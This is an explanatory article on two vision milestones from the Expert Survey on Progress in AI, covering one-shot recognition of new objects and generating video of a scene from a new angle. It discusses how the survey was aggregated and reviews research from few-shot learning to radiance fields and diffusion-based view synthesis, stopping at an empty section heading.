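# Two vision milestones in the expert surveys on AI progress: recognizing an object from one example and filming a scene from a new angle

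## What the surveys asked and what counts as an answer

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which machine learning researchers estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular things. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its best-known results are estimates of when machines will outperform people at everything, but respondents also gave dates for much narrower tasks, or milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Two of these milestones concern vision. The one-shot milestone requires a system to recognize an unfamiliar kind of object in ordinary scenes, given a single labelled picture of it. The new-angle milestone requires a system to produce a realistic video of a scene from a substantially different angle, given a short video of that scene.

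Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) noted in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that respondents expected many of the narrow milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable the individual experts were. That check works only if the outcome is judged against the question the experts were asked, and people often get that question wrong for these two milestones.

### Who answered

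In May and June 2016 the survey team invited 1,634 authors of papers at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them responded (21%). The next round, in 2022, went to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and drew 738 responses (17%), according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For 2023 the team widened the pool to six publication venues and offered $50 for taking part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate among working email addresses.

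Because each respondent got four tasks, drawn at random from the list, far fewer people considered any one task than took the survey. In 2016, 32 people forecast the one-shot milestone and 42 forecast the new-angle milestone. By 2023 each task had around 250 estimates.

### Recognizing a new object

The full wording of the questions is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). For the one-shot milestone, a system gets "only one labeled image of a new object". After that it has to pick the object out in real scenes about as well as an ordinary person would. The example is a platypus: after one picture of the animal, the system should be able to recognize platypuses in nature photos. So "object" here means a kind of thing, and not one particular animal or one particular mug. The question contains four separate conditions:

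- The system gets one labelled image of the new kind of object, and no more.
- The object is new to the system. It may train beforehand on labelled images, but of other objects.
- It has to recognize the object in real scenes and in a wide variety of settings, so a tidy set of centred, well-lit pictures would be too easy a test.
- It has to do this about as well as a typical human. That is a lower bar than perfection, and lower than a zoologist.

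The requirement that the object be new is hard to apply, because a system trained on a large part of the web has very likely already seen pictures of platypuses, many of them near the word "platypus". The wording implies that the system must not have already trained on labelled pictures of the object. It leaves open whether unlabelled pictures are allowed, or pictures with captions that weren't written as labels.

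One-shot learning means learning a new class from a single labelled example, and few-shot learning means learning it from a handful. In zero-shot recognition, the system gets no labelled examples for the task and has to recognize the class from its name or a description. A good zero-shot result therefore demonstrates a different ability from the one in the milestone, which has the system start from a picture.

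The one-shot question included a sentence of background, based on a 2015 paper, stating that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples. After 2016, AI Impacts made small edits to some task descriptions to keep them accurate. For example, it changed a remark that certain Atari games "have posed problems" for one game-playing system to say that they initially did. It left the sentence about hundreds of examples unchanged, so respondents in 2023 still read it in the present tense. It is hard to know whether the sentence led anyone to forecast a later date.

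A related task, the grouping milestone, is next to this one on the list. A system has to sort images of previously unseen objects into the correct classes after training on a similar labelled dataset that contains completely different classes. The classes should resemble those of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image classifiers. The system gets no labelled examples of the new classes, and it only has to group the images, without naming the classes. The question sets no human standard either, and its only criterion is "correctly", with no indication of how many mistakes are acceptable. A system could do well at this task and still fail the one-shot milestone, or pass the one-shot milestone and do badly at this task.

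### Filming a scene from somewhere else

For the new-angle milestone, a system watches a short video and builds a 3D model of the place it shows. The model has to be good enough to yield a second video of the same scene, also realistic, from a "substantially different angle". The example is a walk through a house. Given a video of someone walking through it, the system makes a short video of a walk along a very different path. This one breaks down into five conditions:

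- The input is a short video, and the system has nothing else to go on about this particular scene.
- The system constructs a 3D model of the scene. Read literally, a convincing video that came about in some other way would not be enough.
- The output is a video, and it is realistic.
- It shows the same scene, with the same furniture in the same places.
- The new angle differs substantially from the original one.

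The house example makes the last condition hard to meet, because a camera on a very different path will film the backs of chairs, and perhaps corners or whole rooms that the first camera missed. No method can recover what nobody filmed, so the system has to invent it plausibly. The wording doesn't specify how much invention is compatible with "the same scene" or who judges whether the video is realistic. The survey's task on reading text aloud is stricter about this, since an expert listener must be unable to tell the recording from a voice actor.

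The research field behind this milestone is novel view synthesis, which means producing images of a scene from positions where no camera recorded it. The term also covers tasks outside the milestone, such as producing a single still image from a camera position a few centimetres away or computing a view from hundreds of carefully taken photographs.

Short labels have caused trouble here. In their 2017 paper Grace and colleagues list the milestone as "Generate Video from New Direction", which is accurate but drops the 3D model and the short input. Others shorten it to "generating images from video" or "video from a photograph", and a later scorer of the forecasts mislabelled it too. Those labels suggest that the survey covered the image and video generators that became famous in the 2020s, and it did not. None of the 32 tasks of 2016, which AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* lists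 in full, is to make an image from a text description or to continue a video with its next frames. The creative tasks on that list are about essays, fiction and songs. In 2023 the team added seven more:

- installing the electrical wiring in a house
- fine-tuning a language model
- finding and patching a security flaw
- building a website that takes payments
- replicating a machine learning study
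- carrying out a new machine learning study and writing it up
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics

None of these contain pictures. A system that turns a sentence into a beautiful film clip may use techniques that help with the new-angle milestone, but the clip is not evidence that the system can view a real house and depict it accurately from another angle.

### What "feasible" means

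The survey asked when each task would be feasible. A task counts as feasible once one of the "best resourced labs" could get it working in under a year if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

So a task can be feasible though nobody has done it, perhaps because no lab saw a use for it or the labs that could have done it were busy with something else. The lack of a public demonstration is only some evidence against feasibility, stronger where many groups badly want the result and weaker where hardly anyone would bother. A demonstration that meets every condition proves that the task is feasible, but its date may be later than the date the task became feasible. If a well-funded lab finishes a system after eight months of work, the task was already feasible when the work began. It is therefore easier for anyone scoring the forecasts to show that a milestone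 was feasible by some year than to show that it was not, because the second claim is about a project that never took place.

The respondents also may not have been well placed to judge this. In 2016, 82% of them worked in academia, and in 2023 industry researchers responded at only 61% of the base rate. Many respondents were presumably estimating from outside what a much richer lab could do in a year.

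In the later rounds, the team kept every 2016 task on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. A milestone's inclusion in the 2023 survey therefore doesn't imply that the team considered it unmet.

### From three answers to one date

Respondents gave three estimates for a task rather than a single year. Half of them estimated how many years it would take until the task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The 2017 paper gives the middle period as 25 years, but the questionnaire had 20. Both framings sample a curve of probability rising over time, and a perfectly consistent person's answers would fit the same curve in either.

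Respondents give systematically later forecasts under the fixed-years framing. The clearest case from 2016 is the question about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate and give the two equal weight when combining them.

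To combine them, the team first turns each person's three answers into a full curve. They use the gamma distribution, under which the probability that a task is feasible within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1} e^{-x}\,dx$$

The curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. The shape $k$ controls how spread out the climb is relative to its length, and the scale $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis. The team picks the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

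Suppose someone answers 5, 10 and 20 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve with shape 3.5 and scale 3.15 years comes close, giving 13% at 5 years, 50% at 10 years and 92% at 20 years. No gamma curve can do much better, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally pass through two points but not three, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Some real answers fit a good deal worse. In the worst cases the curve matches two of the points and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% one. These misses have little effect on the combined forecast, which hardly moved when Adamczewski substituted curves that match all three answers exactly.

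What does matter is the next step. The team averages the curves, taking the mean of everyone's probabilities at each year, and the result is the aggregate forecast. Its 50% date can be quite different from the median of the 50% dates that people gave. Take two invented respondents, an optimist with the answers above and a sceptic whose answers are all five times as long:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
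| Optimist's answers (years) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Sceptic's answers (years) | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Median of the two answers | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Average of the two fitted curves | 6 | 20 | 77 |

At year 20 the optimist's curve is at 92% and the sceptic's is at 8%, so the average is 50%, ten years before the median answer. The averaged curve is also much wider than the medians suggest. It reaches 10% early because the optimist's curve alone can raise it that far, and it reaches 90% late because the sceptic's curve must also be high by then.

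Adamczewski found this pattern in the real 2023 answers about human-level AI and about four occupations, where the median gave later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years and one such answer would dominate the average. Adamczewski preferred the median of the curves to the mean, but with very low confidence that it was an improvement.

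## Recognizing a new object from one example

The one-shot question cited three papers to show respondents the state of the field in 2016. The statement that deep networks often need hundreds of examples came from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues. The standard collection of handwritten digits contains 6,000 training pictures of each digit, and the best networks trained on it made about as few mistakes as people. But a person can learn an unfamiliar character from one example, then recognize it in other people's handwriting and tell it apart from similar characters. The paper illustrates the same ability with a new kind of two-wheeled vehicle. It proposes characters as a challenge for machines partly because they are easier to recognize than most objects. Unlike a platypus in a river, characters are flat, stand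 apart from the background and are usually in full view.

### Comparing pictures instead of learning classes

An ordinary image classifier has one output for each class it can recognize, so adding a class requires adding an output and training it on many pictures. In *Siamese Neural Networks for One-shot Image Recognition* (2015), Koch, Zemel and Salakhutdinov avoided this by training a network to predict whether two pictures show the same thing. The network has two identical halves that share their weights. Each half turns one picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final step computes a similarity score from the difference between the two embeddings.

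Even a few examples of each class yield many pairs. If 100 characters are each drawn by 20 people, the 2,000 drawings form about two million pairs. As Kricheli (2021) explains in seminar slides of the same title, the network can then handle new classes without retraining. It compares the new picture with one example of each candidate class and picks the class with the highest score.

Koch's team tested this on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The test-taker sees one drawing of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports error rates of 8.0% for the Siamese network, 13.5% for a conventional network and at most 4.5% for people, who answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. A model that Lake's group had built around pen strokes got 3.3%.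 By 2016, machines could match people at one-shot recognition, but only for characters.

The survey's other citation, *One-Shot Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016), describes a system that is shown a character once and generates variations on it. Lake and colleagues found some of the variations compelling and others too loose to count as the same character. The milestone doesn't require a system to generate anything, although a system that has learned how a class can vary should also be better at recognizing it.

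### Choosing from a short list

Most research on one-shot learning uses an N-way test, in which the system gets one labelled picture from each of N new classes and has to assign further pictures to those classes. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) extended this test from characters to ImageNet photographs in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. They also trained their network on many small tests of the same form, so that training resembled the final task.

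Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the method. A network $f$ turns every picture into an embedding. The prototype $c_k$ of class $k$ is the average embedding of its labelled examples $S_k$:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

With one example per class, the prototype is simply that example's embedding. The system then measures the squared distance $d$ from a new picture $x$ to each prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

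$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d(f(x),\,c_j)}}$$

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that the single examples are at (4, 1) for platypus, (3, 3) for beaver and (0, 2) for duck. A new photo at (4, 2) has squared distances of 1, 2 and 16 from them, so the system gives platypus 73%, beaver 27% and duck almost nothing. A photo of a bicycle is much farther away, at (10, −5), with squared distances of 72, 113 and 149, yet the system gives platypus almost 100%. This happens because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the squared distances, and the system has no "none of these" option.

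That is one reason choosing among five classes is easier than the survey's task. Someone looking for platypuses in nature photos has to reject everything else in nature, including things nobody listed in advance. Having fewer classes also makes the choice easier. If each wrong class independently had a 5% chance of looking like a better match than the right one, a system would be correct 81% of the time with five classes, 38% with 20 and less than 1% with 100.

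Even the short test was hard with photographs. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, Snell and colleagues got 49.4% with five classes and one example each, where guessing gives 20%. With five examples each, they got 68.2%. On Omniglot they got 96.0% with 20 classes, which is similar to human performance, but their version of the test drew the candidates from different alphabets and used rotated characters as extra training classes. When Lake and colleagues retrained the same method on the original test, its error rate rose from 4.0% to 13.7%. The error rate was about 30% when the method had only five alphabets to train on, which is closer to what a person has seen.

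### Classifying by caption

OpenAI's CLIP changed what researchers expected from a system that had no examples of a class. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text. One network embeds the picture and another embeds the text. In each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers the similarity of the N² − N mismatched ones.

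CLIP can classify pictures using any list of names. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a platypus", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. This is zero-shot rather than one-shot recognition, and it works because CLIP was trained on many pictures that appeared near those names.

The paper also tested people, both with and without example pictures. Five people looked at photos of cats and dogs and chose among 37 breeds. They averaged 53.7% with no example pictures and 75.7% with one picture of each breed. A second picture did not raise the average. CLIP got 93.5% with no examples, so it knew more breeds than the volunteers did. Its higher score doesn't show that it is better at learning from one example, because breeds such as the beagle were hardly new to it.

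CLIP was poor at using a few examples. Across the paper's test collections, choosing by caption did about as well as a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of four labelled pictures per class. With fewer pictures, the classifier did worse. People gained 22 points from a single picture of each breed, while CLIP typically did worse when it had one picture per class instead of the class names. The paper treats this as a limitation of how the team adapted CLIP to examples, and a better method might use both the names and the pictures.

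### Finding the object in a real scene

The milestone involves real scenes, so a system may have to find the object as well as name it. The closest regular test is the few-shot object detection competition at NTIRE, a computer vision workshop. Systems see one, five or ten labelled instances of each class, then draw a box around each object and label it. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses objects, places boxes badly or raises false alarms.

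Qiu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026*, tested systems on underwater scenes, parked cars and car damage. One track allowed any training data. In the other, teams could use only COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photos, as their source. The winners of the two tracks scored as follows:

| | Underwater scenes | Parked cars | Car damage |
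|---|---|---|---|
| Any training data, 1 example | 57.0 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| Any training data, 10 examples | 58.1 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| COCO only, 1 example | 23.0 | 41.5 | 21.8 |
| COCO only, 10 examples | 31.1 | 51.9 | 36.3 |

Broad training helped far more than nine extra examples did. The unrestricted winner barely improved with more examples, and on parked cars it did not improve at all. It also used the names of the classes, which a language model expanded into descriptions for the detector to search for, so its one-shot scores partly reflect what it could do with no examples. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the test classes were new to such broadly trained models, and cars certainly weren't. The restricted scores are a better test of learning from one example, but not a perfect one, because the winning team there added pictures from an image generator and labels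 from a vision-language model (a model that takes both pictures and text).

Another system, Meta's SAM 3, does take a picture of the object as its instruction. A user draws a box around one dog, and the system outlines every dog in the photo. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports average precision of 76.8 on COCO from one such box, against 58.8 from the word alone. A picture can evidently give this system information that a name doesn't. But the example comes from the photo being searched, so the other dogs were photographed by the same camera in the same lighting, and are often the same breed. The test also leaves out photos that don't contain the object.

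Deciding whether the object is there at all is a weak point. Carion and colleagues gave SAM 3 short phrases, including some that matched nothing in the photo, and it reached 74% of their estimate of human performance. For judging only whether the object was present, its correlation with the right answers was 0.82, compared with 0.94 for humans.

### Objects too new to be in the training data

Two groups in 2026 tried to test models on things the models could not have learned about beforehand. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) used 297 species, mostly animals, that biologists had first described since 2025. A model got one picture of a new species and three pictures of other species, marked as not the new one. It then had to classify further pictures as showing the new species or not.

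The measure is balanced accuracy: the average of the share of correct pictures that a model accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. The results depended heavily on how closely related the other species were:

| | Same genus | Same family | Same order | Same class | Same phylum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.757 | 0.791 | 0.829 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.944 | 0.926 |
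| DINOv2 | 0.639 | 0.677 | 0.723 | 0.918 | 0.818 |

DINOv2 is a network trained on images without labels, and in this test it only compared embeddings. The commercial models beat it at every level, but all three models were much better at telling a new frog from a lizard than from another frog in the same genus.

The three counterexamples don't obviously break the survey's rules, which allow labelled images of other objects. But they help, particularly when they show close relatives of the target, and accuracy generally rose as models got more of them. A system with only the one picture would probably do worse. The pictures of new species also came from articles about their discovery, while those of other species came from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife observations, so a model might tell the two groups apart by style. Pictures from one article may also show the same few specimens,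 which wouldn't meet the survey's requirement for a "wide variety of settings".

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) invented objects so that models would not have already seen them. An image generator made 30 objects that resemble nothing real, along with hybrids and familiar things, and the team gave each one a made-up name. The team then altered the pictures step by step, for example by removing parts or changing the texture. Thirty people and five models rated from 1 to 7 whether the name still applied.

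People and models mostly agreed on which kinds of change mattered, with shape counting for more than colour, but the models extended names to changed objects too readily. After ten rounds of removing parts or bending the shape, people's ratings averaged below 3, while most models' ratings stayed between 4 and 6. In 30% of trials, Qwen2-VL, a small open model, accepted that two completely different objects could share a name. The models tested were small or dated, such as GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these failures are weak evidence of what the best labs could do by late 2026.

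### What counts as a new object

The platypus example no longer works well as a test. If a model already knows the animal from the web, nobody can tell whether being shown one picture of a platypus helped it find others in nature photos. Hiding the name may not solve this, because the model may still recognize the animal.

A newly described species is better, though people may have posted photographs of the animal online for years under the name of a relative. The articles that describe it may also enter the training data of later models, which is a problem for a test with species from 2025 and models from 2026. Ogata and colleagues say only that the descriptions are unlikely to appear widely in that data.

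A product released last week can't be in the training data of a model that finished training last month. But a new kettle looks a lot like other kettles, so recognizing it as a kettle is trivial, and the test is to tell it from last year's version. A model with a search engine could also find more pictures of it, and then it would no longer be working from one example. Invented objects are certain to be new, but nobody has photos of them in kitchens and forests, so Tür and colleagues had to generate their scenes, starting from objects on a white background.

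The rule allows the system to train on *other* objects and, taken literally, does not limit how many. A model may have seen a billion pictures of other things, and even unlabelled pictures of the target, without breaking it. Captions are the difficult case, because a photo captioned "platypus at Taronga Zoo" is in practice a labelled image of a platypus, even if nobody wrote the caption to train a classifier. A reasonable reading is that broad pretraining breaks the rule only for objects whose names and pictures appear together in the pretraining data.

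People have the same kind of advantage. An adult who learns "platypus" from one picture has spent decades looking at animals, perhaps including ducks and beavers, so it would be odd to deny a machine that background. Lake and colleagues would object to the amount of background, because they want machines to learn from about as much experience as people have, and most people know only one or a few alphabets. That is a sensible goal for research on learning, but the survey's question doesn't include it.

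### The case for and against

Someone who thinks the milestone is met could argue that it requires matching a typical human, and that typical humans given one picture per breed in the CLIP study mislabelled about a quarter of the cats and dogs. General-purpose models without task-specific training separate new species from distant relatives with a balanced accuracy above 0.9. A platypus looks very different from every other living animal, so it should be an easy case. The survey question was also about what a rich lab could do in a year if it tried, which should be better than a university group's results from prompting an off-the-shelf model.

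The doubter can reply that 0.975 is less impressive than it sounds. If 10 of 1,000 nature photos show the new animal, and the model's error rate is the same for photos with and without it, the model will find nearly all 10 but also wrongly flag about 25 others. A person looking for platypuses would hardly ever make that mistake. The scores for close relatives are much lower, and Ogata's main results include no human score, so we can't tell whether 0.76 within a genus is better or worse than a typical person would do. The NTIRE results also lack a human score. The two studies that did compare people with models tested different tasks. The CLIP study gave examples to people and names to the model, and Tür's team asked about altered pictures of mostly artificial objects.

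That is a good argument against calling the milestone demonstrated, but a weaker one against calling it feasible. A lab could remove every picture and mention of a few hundred animals and household objects from its training data, train a model on the rest, and test it against ordinary people with one picture of each. A system built for the purpose would probably do at least as well as people on distinctive objects. CLIP gives some reason for caution, because a model trained on broad data can recognize many objects without being good at learning new ones. Its training data contained almost nothing resembling the standard handwritten digits, and Radford and colleagues found that it classified 88% of them correctly, worse than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. The models of 2026 are far stronger, but it is still mostly a guess whether they learn a truly unfamiliar kind of object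 from one picture as well as people do.

The milestone was probably feasible by late 2026 for objects as distinctive as the platypus. The evidence is inconclusive for objects with close lookalikes, mainly because none of these studies measured how well people do.

### Sorting new objects without labels

Many of the same methods apply to the grouping milestone, where the new classes come with no labelled examples. A system can embed all the pictures and look for clusters. Prototypical networks rely on new classes forming clusters, and the labelled example only shows the system where each cluster is. Without that example, the system also has to work out how many clusters there are and how finely to divide them, since five breeds of dog could reasonably form one group or five.

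The DINOv2 results are indirect evidence on this, because the network only compared embeddings and had learned without labels. Its 0.918 for species of the same class suggests that pictures of an unfamiliar species have similar embeddings, and its 0.639 within a genus suggests that neighbouring clusters overlap. The survey asked about classes like those of ImageNet, which range from dog breeds to furniture, so a system would have to distinguish both very different classes and very similar ones. Because the question sets no error limit, a system that did well on furniture and poorly on dogs could be counted as either a success or a failure.

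## Making a video of a scene from a new angle

A system can attempt the new-angle milestone by working out the scene's 3D layout from the video and rendering it from a new position, or by generating what a camera in that position would plausibly have recorded. The first method can't show parts of the scene that the original camera missed, and the second can show things that aren't in the scene. Most recent systems combine the two.

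### Reconstructing what the camera filmed

The first step in reconstruction is to work out where the camera was. Software finds distinctive details, such as the corner of a painting, and matches them from one frame to the next. As the camera moves sideways, nearby details shift across the image more than distant ones. With enough matches, the software can solve for the camera's position in every frame and the 3D positions of the details. This technique, called structure from motion, is older than the survey.

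The result is only a sparse cloud of points, so the next step is to fit a fuller representation of the scene. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) used a neural radiance field, a small network that takes a position in space and a viewing direction and outputs a density and a colour. The density depends only on the position, but the colour can also change with the direction, so a polished table can look shiny from only some angles.

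To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and samples $N$ points along it. The pixel's colour is

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,(1 - e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i})\,c_i, \qquad T_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\sigma_j\delta_j\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour at sample $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the density and $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next sample. The term in brackets is the sample's opacity, from 0 in empty air to almost 1 at a solid surface. $T_i$ is the share of the ray that reaches the sample. The pixel is the sum of the colours along the ray, each weighted by its sample's opacity times $T_i$. Suppose a ray crosses a thin curtain that blocks 10%, then a chair that blocks 90% of what remains, then a solid wall. The curtain gets a weight of 0.10, the chair 0.81 and the wall 0.09.

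Training adjusts the network until its rendered pixels match the recorded ones. Mildenhall's team used between 20 and 62 phone photos of each real scene and estimated the camera positions with structure from motion. They held back an eighth of the photos for testing. Training took one to two days per scene on a single graphics processor.

The main measure was peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a rendered picture with a real one, pixel by pixel. At 20 decibels (dB) the typical error is 10% of the full brightness range, and at 10 dB it is 32%. The radiance fields averaged 26.5 dB on the held-back photos of real scenes, an error of about 5%.

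*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) replaced the network with one to five million soft ellipsoids, called Gaussians. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that varies with viewing direction. The program starts from the structure-from-motion points, then adjusts, adds and removes Gaussians to match the photos. To render an image, it projects the Gaussians onto it and blends them from front to back, with essentially the same formula. The input is again photos of a static scene with known camera positions. The main gain is speed, since the method renders high-definition video in real time.

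### Why distant views fail

Both methods fit the scene to the recorded pictures, so the fit doesn't correct mistakes that none of those pictures reveal. If the camera filmed only the front of an armchair, the fit doesn't determine the back. Even the front can have the wrong shape. *NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) describes a "shape-radiance ambiguity": because colour can change with viewing direction, a wrong shape with suitable colours could reproduce every photo. The original design mostly avoids this problem, but a good match to the recorded frames still doesn't guarantee a good view from elsewhere.

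*WildCity* (2026) reports a direct test on street scenes. The virtual camera moved 1, 3 and then 5 metres to the side of the recorded path, and even over these short distances, the pictures from every method got worse as the camera moved farther away.

### Generating what the camera missed

A diffusion model generates pictures or video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Training on many videos teaches it what rooms and streets usually look like, so it can fill in surfaces that no frame shows.

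*TrajectoryCrafter* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a single video. It estimates how far away each pixel is, which turns the video into a moving cloud of coloured points. It then renders that cloud along the new camera path. The renders have roughly the right geometry but are full of holes. A video diffusion model takes the renders, a map of the holes and the original video, and produces 49 complete frames.

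Few training videos show the same moments from two angles, so Yu's team made substitutes by projecting ordinary videos to a random viewpoint and back, which left realistic holes. They then trained the model to restore the original videos. They tested it on five scenes that a handheld camera and a fixed camera had filmed at the same time. Given the handheld video, the system scored 14.2 dB for reproducing the fixed camera's view, compared with 11.3 dB for a method that only reconstructs the scene.

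*SpatialCrafter* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order. Its diffusion model generates extra views from a few photos, and a second network converts the generated video into Gaussians. With three photos per scene, the system reached 17.3 dB, compared with 12.8 dB for a strong radiance field method without generation. The output is an explicit 3D model, but it can inherit mistakes from the generated frames. *Aligning Misaligned Benchmarks for Single-View Novel View Synthesis* (Tseng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system with this problem. It scored 18.4 dB when the generated frames only set the Gaussians' starting positions, and 17.5 dB when the Gaussians also had to match those frames.

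Van Hoorick, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced *AnyView*, a diffusion model that takes the video and the camera positions for both paths and generates the new video directly, without a 3D model. They also built a benchmark, AnyViewBench, from driving, robotics and human activity scenes recorded by several synchronized cameras. A typical task is to produce the view from a car's front-left camera given only the video from its front camera. On data unlike its training data, AnyView averaged 11.6 dB, while five earlier systems scored between 10.3 and 11.1, the highest being TrajectoryCrafter.

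These scores are very low. Two unrelated pictures score just under 10 dB, according to Tseng and colleagues. But PSNR is a harsh measure here, because a sensible guess about an unseen area can score as badly as nonsense. In one AnyView clip, a car pauses at a green light before turning left. The model added an oncoming black car that the input video never showed, and a car really was there. Small errors of position also lower the score. Tseng's team raised one system's score from 14.5 to 22.0 dB just by aligning its camera with the test photos and scoring only the areas visible in both views.

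*SceneAnything* (Xue, Hadadan and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest match to the survey's wording. It turns one ordinary video into a scene made of separate 3D objects. Vision models first estimate camera positions, depth and outlines. AI agents then write programs that build each object in the graphics software Blender, including its unseen sides, which the system records as inferred. Other agents compare each revision with the previous version, and the system keeps the revision only if it passes their comparison and a set of automatic checks. The agents' output costs about $47 for a typical scene.

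Xue's team compared views from new cameras with the most similar original frame. They used a network that measures how similar the content of two images is. On ten scenes, their system scored 0.53, while three reconstruction methods scored at most 0.38. This result is evidence that the new views show the right kinds of things, though perhaps not in exactly the right places. Areas that were not filmed generally have less detail than filmed ones, and the system does not attempt to reconstruct people.

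### Do the generated views fit together?

Every frame of a generated video can look realistic even if the frames don't show one coherent place. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026) reports that leading video generators make geometric errors that common measures of visual quality don't detect. According to *GeoT2V-Bench* (2026), comparing neighbouring frames isn't enough either, because they can be consistent with each other even when the whole clip doesn't fit a stable 3D scene.

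Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Orbia*, tested 27 models on 720 cases. A model gets one picture, a description and a camera path that leaves the visible area and later returns. The benchmark measures whether the original scene is still there on return, and whether newly invented areas look the same on a second visit. It also tests whether the video describes a single 3D space, partly by fitting Gaussians to 64 generated frames and checking how well they predict 16 others. The average scores out of 100 were:

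| | 19 world models | 8 image-to-video models |
|---|---|---|
| Following the requested camera path | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| Preserving the original scene | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| Keeping invented areas the same | 57.3 | 59.6 |
| Describing a single 3D space | 59.7 | 69.9 |

The ordinary video generators produced more coherent spaces but were poor at moving the camera where the test required, and the milestone needs both coherence and camera control. It is hard to tell from such scores how often a viewer would notice a problem, but video generators clearly do not yet routinely keep a kitchen the same from one visit to the next.

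### Image generators, video generators and world models

Text-to-image and text-to-video models start from a description, so their output doesn't have to match a real scene. Image-to-video models start from a real picture, but a picture gives them much less information about the scene than a video would.

Interactive world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 come closer, because they generate video continuously as a user moves the viewpoint through a scene. In Lu's tests they also started from one picture, and after a few steps most of what they showed was invented. Genie 3 scored 61.0 for preserving the original scene and 54.4 for keeping invented areas consistent.

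The table compares these technologies with the systems above on the milestone's conditions:

| | Starts from a short video | Builds a 3D model | Makes a realistic video | Shows the same real scene | Handles a very different angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | No | No | Still pictures only | No | Not addressed |
| Text-to-video | No | Usually not | Yes | No | Not addressed |
| World models | Usually a picture or text | Some do | Mostly | In part | Yes, with errors |
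| Gaussian splatting | Yes, with known cameras | Yes | Near the recorded path | Yes | No |
| TrajectoryCrafter | Yes | A point cloud | Mostly | Mostly | Moderate changes |
| AnyView | Yes, with known cameras | No | Often | In part | Yes, with errors |
| SceneAnything | Yes | Yes | In part | Mostly | Yes, with less detail |

### The input and the 3D model

The input is no longer much of an obstacle. In *SceneScribe-1M*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automatically estimated camera positions and depth for a million ordinary videos, selecting source videos five seconds to a minute long. Their software can handle moving objects and cameras that barely change position, both of which cause trouble for older methods. They filtered out videos with problems such as strong lens distortion, so their results don't cover everything people film.

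Whether AnyView meets the survey's 3D model requirement depends on interpretation. Read literally, the question excludes AnyView, however good its videos are. Someone could object that the 3D model was only a means to the video, and that the network must represent space somehow. When Van Hoorick's team estimated the camera's movement from the generated videos, its direction was off by 1.8 degrees on unfamiliar data, a smaller error than any rival method's. But AnyView doesn't guarantee consistent geometry, so two videos of the same hallway may not match.

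This may not matter much for feasibility. A lab can fit Gaussians to a model's frames to get a 3D model if the frames are consistent, and if they aren't, the video doesn't show a single scene anyway.

### The house, room by room

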